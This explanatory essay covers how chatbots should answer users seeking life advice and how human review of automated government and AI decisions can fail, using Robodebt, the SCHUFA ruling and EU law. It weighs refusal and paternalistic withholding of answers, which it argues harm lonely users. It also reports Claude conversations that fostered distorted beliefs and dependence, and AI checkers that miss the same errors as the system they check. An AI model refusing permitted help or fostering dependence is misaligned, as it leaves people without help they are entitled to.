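The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. The constitution also says that Claude should protect people's ability to think independently. People can still trust an AI as they would a good doctor or encyclopedia, as long as their trust depends on whether it is actually reliable.

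OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and OpenAI added new defaults to support it.

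The Model Spec also discusses what a chatbot should do when it thinks a user is about to make a mistake. A passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of an angry email that the user might regret sending. The chatbot can point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz reads this as an instruction to warn people who are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

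OpenAI had argued for such restraint in March 2026, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a good reason for a chatbot not to overrule people, but it applies less when a user asks for a judgement, because the chatbot would then be following an instruction by giving one.

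Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and asked the public to comment. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft focuses on keeping advanced AI under human control and is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

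A user can have full control over a chatbot and still give up control over his own decisions. The chatbot could stop whenever he tells it to, yet write all his messages to his wife because he keeps asking it to. The rules that matter for him cover what a chatbot should do when obeying him means taking over his judgement.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of the obvious examples, since most people would be glad of a warning. A user who wants the chatbot to settle a question about her life is a harder case.

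### "Just tell me"

Suppose Helen has lived with her partner for six years. One night she tells a chatbot that he criticises her friends, that he has twice read her messages after she asked him not to, and that they have just had a row about money. She ends with "Should I leave my partner, just tell me."

The chatbot could give her the verdict she asked for, such as "Leave him. He's controlling, and you deserve better." That may be right, but the chatbot has heard only her side, an hour after a row. It would also be telling her what kind of person he is, and other people's states of mind were the most common subject of reality distortion in the Claude conversations. And it would be deciding how much six years together should weigh against his faults without asking what those years mean to her.

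The chatbot could instead refuse, and tell her that only she can decide. That avoids influencing her, but it doesn't help her decide. She may not have realised that a partner reading her messages after being asked to stop is more serious than a row about money. She might then turn to a less careful chatbot, or to a friend who has always disliked him.

A third possibility is for the assistant to give a frank opinion and leave the weighing to her. It might say, "From what you've told me, I'd lean towards leaving, mainly because he kept reading your messages after you asked him to stop. I've only heard your side, and a row tonight could make everything look worse. If he admitted it was wrong and stopped, I'd be much less sure. What would you miss most if you left?"

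This reply answers Helen's question and tells her which fact matters most, so she can disagree. It also separates what the chatbot can judge from what it can't, much as Ruth could rely on a program's survival forecast while deciding for herself what her voice was worth. The reply still isn't neutral, because giving reasons can make people defer more, as happened in the hiring experiment described earlier. The chatbot might reduce its influence a little by asking Helen which way she is leaning before it gives an opinion.

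| | What Helen gets | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | A quick, clear answer | She acts on a one-sided account and on someone else's priorities |
| **Refusal** | Freedom from the chatbot's influence | She misses a warning sign or asks a worse adviser |
| **Frank opinion** | An answer with reasons she can dispute | She follows the opinion and ignores the rest |

The frank opinion seems best for Helen, but not for everyone who types the same words. If her partner had hit her, the chatbot should tell her plainly that she may be in danger and explain how to get help. Sharma and colleagues also think safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis.

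Her history with the chatbot matters too. A direct opinion is easy to defend the first time she asks. If she has asked every night for a month, and has the chatbot write every text she sends him, another good answer may only strengthen the habit. The chatbot could mention the pattern and suggest that she talk to someone who knows them both. Anthropic admits that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and can miss patterns that build up over time. A chatbot can notice these patterns only if it remembers earlier conversations, and some people don't want it to.

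### The charge of paternalism

Helen could reasonably object to this care. She is an adult who asked for an answer. She may have spent a year thinking about leaving, discussed it with her sister, and want one more opinion without a discussion of her values. A chatbot that replies with questions treats her as if she hasn't thought about it, but one message isn't enough to tell.

*Paternalism* means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and deferring to someone is also a choice. People ask priests, parents and old friends to tell them what to do, and in some families it would be strange to end a marriage without following an elder's advice. A company that trains its chatbot to make everyone decide for themselves is promoting a particular ideal of how to live. Sharma and colleagues say that people must discover their values for themselves and that an AI which substitutes its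 own judgement risks disempowering them. But a user might have discovered that she values guidance more than independence. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

Withholding answers also has costs, and they fall on people whom the rule was never meant to protect. Suppose a straight verdict harms a share *s* of the people who ask for one, each by an amount *H*, and benefits each of the others by *B*. Refusing everyone does more good than harm only if:

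*s* × *H* > (1 − *s*) × *B*

Moderate or severe potential for distortion was found in 8% of relationship conversations. If *s* is 8%, refusal is justified only when *H* is more than 11.5 times *B*. This value of *s* is probably too high, because most of those people may have come to no harm, and a lower *s* would make refusal even harder to justify.

When a user asks which restaurant to book for an anniversary, *H* is nowhere near that large, and a chatbot should just answer. *H* could be that large when the question is whether to leave a partner, since someone who ends a good relationship on a chatbot's advice loses a great deal. The benefit may also be smaller than it seems. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people readily took an AI's advice about their lives but felt no better for it in the long run. That result is an average, though,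 and the advice could still have helped a few people leave a dangerous home.

The formula compares a verdict only with a refusal, but the chatbot could also give a frank opinion. This would give most people nearly all the benefit of a verdict and do less harm to those who might follow a verdict blindly, so the paternalism objection is much weaker against a frank opinion than against a refusal. Helen gets her answer and can ignore the question at the end. If she says she has heard enough questions and wants a yes or no, the chatbot can say "yes, I think so" without pretending to know more than it does.

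Turning away users who defer to a chatbot would be especially hard on lonely people. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. Such people are also the least likely to have someone who will contradict the chatbot when it is wrong.

### What the user would endorse on reflection

Defenders of a more cautious chatbot can answer that it would be applying the user's standards instead of its own. On this view, the chatbot should treat Helen as she would want if she were rested, well informed and able to think the matter over. This allows a lot of deference. Most people would never regret letting a chatbot choose a font, and a student who wants to pass an exam unaided would probably endorse getting hints. People gave high ratings in the moment, but some regretted sending Claude's messages, which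 is why a developer might want a standard other than immediate approval.

The standard is hard to apply because the chatbot has to guess what Helen would think on reflection from a few paragraphs written late at night. If it guesses that she would want to stay, and stresses the reasons for staying, it is steering her based on a decision she never made. OpenAI's Model Spec warns against this mistake. The chatbot can more safely use its guess to raise a point or suggest waiting until morning than to justify withholding an answer.

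Later approval is also a poor test, as it was for Forethought's guardian angel. The people who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's help still rated their conversations highly, and many of them might do so a year later. Requiring people to reflect with accurate information works well enough for someone who believes that the police are following him, but less well for Helen. She may be glad she left if the chatbot persuades her that independence matters more than companionship, or glad she stayed if it persuades her of the opposite, and no fact shows which of those later selves was really hers.

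The chatbot can avoid some guesswork by asking her, "Do you want my opinion, or help thinking it through?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and lets her choose how much to defer. Sharma and colleagues count asking for consent as one way a chatbot can avoid taking over a user's judgement. Someone in distress may choose badly, so she could also set a preference on a calmer day, for example that the chatbot should never draft a message to her partner after midnight. She would have to be able to change that preference, though, and she might do so late at night while distressed.

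Developers could also train chatbots on more than immediate ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest using people's long-term outcomes and having chatbots check in with users from time to time. Researchers could randomly give people who ask for personal advice either verdicts or frank opinions, then ask them three months later what they did, why they did it, and whether they regret it. Their reasons would help show whether people with no regrets had deferred to the chatbot, because someone whose only reason is that the chatbot told her to do it has probably let it decide for her.

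## Does putting a human in the loop keep people in control?

People who ask a chatbot for advice can decide how far to follow it, but they have much less choice when a bank or a government office uses AI to make decisions about them. The usual safeguard is a *human in the loop*, an employee who must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect.

Suppose Marta works in a benefits office. A program compares records and recommends stopping payments to people who seem to be earning too much. Nobody loses their benefits until Marta clicks "approve", but she gets 240 files in an eight-hour day, or two minutes each. Marta formally makes every decision, but she may have little control over any of them.

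### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

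- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 is unusual for a law in that it names a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the developer's duty is to enable *awareness* of it, which may achieve little, given how poorly a warning protected the medical students from faulty alerts. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add that many other things can impair a reviewer, and that Article 14 leaves out some of them, such as exhaustion and poor motivation.

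Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The separation matters because Skitka and her colleagues found that two people working as a crew caught no more errors than one.

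None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems like Marta's and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU delayed them partly so that companies would have the technical standards they need to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains.

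An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even these require safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision.

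An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having a person approve whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), often called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but would not say how it had weighed the facts. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

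The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman couldn't have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

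If Marta approves nearly everything, the same reasoning suggests that the program is really making the decisions. But the ruling was about a score that one company sent to another, and the court didn't say how much influence is too much. Another court would have to decide whether the ruling covers a recommendation that stays within one office.

The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, and the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

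### Do oversight rules ask for abilities people lack?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials must be free to use their own judgement, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three kinds of policy depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't reliably do this.

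Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Their overrides therefore introduced new unfairness, which fits the earlier finding that a reviewer can make a good system less accurate.

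Green also objects that human oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have given him the same one without the score. Green replies that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores that can't change any. Telling judges to use their discretion didn't settle whether the scores were good enough to use.

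Green would require agencies to show in writing that an algorithm suits a decision before they adopt it. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the decision could be mostly automatic. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should make it alone. In cases between these two, people should decide without the algorithm unless experiments show that it helps them.

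The agency would also have to test whether its staff can oversee the algorithm, ideally with ordinary people first and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process, in which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

One objection is that this puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, even when the current process is worse. Meehl's formulas often beat experts, so a two-year approval process could mean two more years of bad decisions. Green rightly answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms, but it may not make them.

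Green may also be too pessimistic about reviewers. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors, and Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight because it sometimes fails. But this doesn't refute Green's main proposal, because if some reviewers catch errors and others don't, an office should find out which kind it has before relying on them.

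### The nearest person gets the blame

Even a reviewer with little control can be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers reported that the main cause was human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level. Operators estimated the level from a tank that misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

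Elish argues that focusing on the last person who touched the controls obscures the role of those who designed the controls, cut the maintenance or failed to enforce the rules. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, and their actions clearly made the accident worse.

Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

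If Marta wrongly stops someone's payments, the computer will have a record of her click, but probably not of the meeting where her managers decided that two minutes was enough.

### What would give Marta real control?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human in the loop isn't enough for control. They propose two conditions for control, and although they wrote mainly about weapons, they meant these conditions to apply more widely.

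Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter and to the relevant facts. They describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were usually right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. We can test Marta's program by asking whether it would still have flagged a man's payments if he had earned nothing while claiming them. If so, it fails the condition, because it isn't responding to the relevant facts.

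Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This condition fails easily because the knowledge and the sense of responsibility can belong to different people. For example, the developers may know the program's weaknesses but think the benefits office should check its output, while the office accepts responsibility but overestimates the program.

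Sterz and colleagues focus on the individual reviewer, who they think can reduce harm only if she meets four conditions.

| What a reviewer needs | Marta's situation |
|---|---|
| **Power to intervene** | She can reject a recommendation, but this is worth little if a manager routinely reverses her |
| **Understanding** | She sees a summary of the person's income and has no time to ask for payslips |
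| **Self-control** | After 150 similar files, she may be too tired or bored to pay attention |
| **Fitting intentions** | She wants to be fair, but her bonus depends on how many files she finishes |

Marta clearly has some power to intervene, and she may have good intentions, but with two minutes per file she doesn't have enough understanding, or probably enough self-control. By this standard she isn't an effective overseer. Article 14 would help with some of these problems, since it covers the power to override the system and an understanding of how it works. Sterz and colleagues note that it barely addresses intentions, so it would not obviously rule out her bonus.

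The system could still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions without Marta. If the program responds to the right facts, and a manager understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it, people may have meaningful control even though her click adds nothing. A person need not be close to a decision to control it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that control doesn't make a system good. A minister who knowingly orders a program that cuts off people entitled to benefits has control of it and is using it to do wrong.

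It also helps to ask how many mistakes a reviewer actually prevents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says this depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them and whether her intervention works. We can treat these as three probabilities and multiply them:

chance of fixing a mistake = chance it is detectable × chance she notices it × chance her intervention works

Suppose half of the program's mistakes are visible in the file, Marta notices 40% of those in two minutes, and her rejections stand 90% of the time. She then fixes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%, of the mistakes. With more time to read each file, she might notice all the visible ones, but she would still fix only 45% of all the mistakes. To fix more, she needs information that isn't in the file.

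### Robodebt

In *The necessity of judgment*, Malpas describes Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover benefits. The welfare agency launched it in 2016 to compare people's tax records with the income they had declared, and sent out notices demanding repayment. The process was fully computerised, and many recipients complained that their debts were wrong. After a legal challenge, the government accepted that the scheme was unlawful, repaid the money and eventually apologised.

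A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. The main flaw it described was income averaging. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost his job, and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting that he earned nothing in those months. Robodebt would spread his yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, as if he had earned A$1,000 in each. It would then demand money back unless he could prove otherwise.

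Robodebt offers some evidence about human review, but not about how well AI makes decisions, because it used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. A reviewer with time to do that would have caught many of the false debts, while one like Marta, with two minutes and only the averaged figure, would have caught very few.

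More careful staff would not have fixed the underlying problem either. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law, and it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Senior officials and ministers had the power to stop it. Since they already had an internal warning, the published justification and outside approval that Green demands would probably have helped more than another internal check.

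### The school in Minab

Much less is known about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. It also reports that Maven, a military AI system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

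Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI contributed or how much each cause contributed.

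Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any (The Next Web, 2026). Whether people had meaningful control depends not just on whether a human approved the target, but on what that person could see, how long they had to decide, and whether they could have refused.

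The speed of the campaign doesn't answer these questions. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once, and they may have studied some targets for months. If the intelligence was out of date, more time might not have helped, because a reviewer checking the target against the same old records would have found a match. Before the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, its officers made that kind of check every hour.

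### Checking fewer cases properly

Marta's office could ask her to study a random sample of files instead of approving all of them. Spending 20 minutes on each of 24 files would take eight hours, the same as spending two minutes on each of 240. She would have time to phone an employer, so she could find mistakes that aren't visible in the file.

Suppose the program is wrong about 12 of the 240 people each day. If Marta spends two minutes on each person, she fixes about two of those mistakes a day. If she instead studies 24 random files a day and finds 80% of the mistakes in them, she finds about one. But after a month of 20 working days, she has found about 19 mistakes and knows a good deal about why they happened. If half of them involve seasonal workers, the office can fix that fault, prevent about six mistakes a day, and look for people it has already harmed.

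Sampling works best when mistakes have a common cause, as they did in Robodebt. If the mistakes are all different, the office learns less from the sample and Marta fixes fewer of them than before. Still, a sample can reveal a lot. Experts in the Kenyan trial reviewed a sample of warnings and discovered how much good advice went unused.

The drawback is that the other 216 people each day could lose their income before anyone looks at their file. Their cases would also clearly be automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the office would need a law that authorises them and provides safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act is more flexible, since outside remote identification it doesn't require a person to approve every output.

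The office could reduce the risk by sending Marta the most doubtful cases as well as random ones. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the program lists every answer it can't rule out. The program decides if the list has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people with such a list have been more accurate than people who could choose any answer. Marta would still need the random cases, because the program can be wrong even when it lists only one answer.

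### Testing the reviewers

An office can estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose Marta's manager plants 50 wrong recommendations over a month, and Marta catches 10 of them, or 20%. If she also caught 48 real mistakes that month, there were probably about 240 real mistakes in total, and she missed about 190. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The office must also make sure that the planted mistakes can't affect anyone's payments.

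Planted mistakes may also improve people's attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked participants to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage, which makes threats less rare for screening staff. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later.

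Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if it failed more often. The office can limit this problem by telling Marta straight after each planted mistake that it was a test, so that she doesn't blame the program. It should also use the results to assess the arrangement before assessing her. If she catches only 20% of the planted mistakes at two minutes per file, the office has reason to change the workload, and disciplining her would blame her for a failure of the arrangement.

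### Time and the authority to refuse

The experiments with time limits and compulsory pauses described earlier gave little sign that more time helps people tell good advice from bad. Extra time probably helps most when people can use it to get new information, as Marta could by phoning an employer.

Authority has similar limits. Green points out that judges can already override risk scores and often do it badly. But without authority, even an excellent reviewer can't change a decision. Reviewers must also be able to use their authority in practice. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must write a report whenever they override a system may go along with it to avoid explaining themselves. A fairer rule would make Marta explain a random selection of her approvals as well as her rejections.

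The office should also separate her pay from the number of files she approves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make reviewers more inclined to do the job well. That is plausible, but the proposal is based on workshops and theories of job design, and whether happier reviewers catch more mistakes still needs to be tested.

### Letting people appeal

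If the man who lost his job in December can appeal before his payments stop, he can show his last payslip and correct the mistake in minutes. Appeals can therefore add information that the program lacks and that Marta couldn't get from the file, however carefully she read it.

Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people after a decision has harmed them. Many don't know about the right or can't afford to use it, and the review can be slow. The person who hears the appeal may also be no better than anyone else at judging the algorithm. The office could meet part of this objection by continuing payments until it has heard the appeal, though it would then lose some money to people who really were overpaid.

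Successful appeals don't necessarily change the system. During Robodebt, a tribunal ruled in several cases from 2017 that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt, but the Royal Commission found that the government neither challenged those rulings nor changed its method. The government kept sending out debt notices for more than two years. The SCHUFA case had wider effects because it led to a ruling that binds courts across the EU. An office that takes appeals seriously has to count them, look for patterns and stop using the program if the appeals reveal a serious fault.

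Appeals also reveal only some kinds of mistake, because people complain when they wrongly lose money but hardly anyone reports wrongly receiving it. Checking a random sample of decisions can reveal both kinds.

### AI that helps the reviewer

Marta's office could give her a second AI system to check the first. Suppose it flags 9 of the program's 12 daily mistakes, along with 11 recommendations that are right. Marta then has 20 files to study and 24 minutes for each. If she corrects 80% of the 9 flagged mistakes, she fixes about seven a day instead of two.

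There is some evidence that this can work, since the AI critique in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved doctors' diagnoses. But the checker will be much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the program, and different language models often make the same mistakes. The office should therefore choose a checker that works differently or has access to different records.

Marta also now depends on the checker to tell her where to look, and she will probably ignore the 220 files it doesn't flag. Suppose an update to the program causes a new kind of mistake, and the checker now flags only 3 of the 12. Marta would see fewer problems each day and could easily think the program had improved. To notice that the checker was failing, she would have to keep studying a few random files that it had passed.
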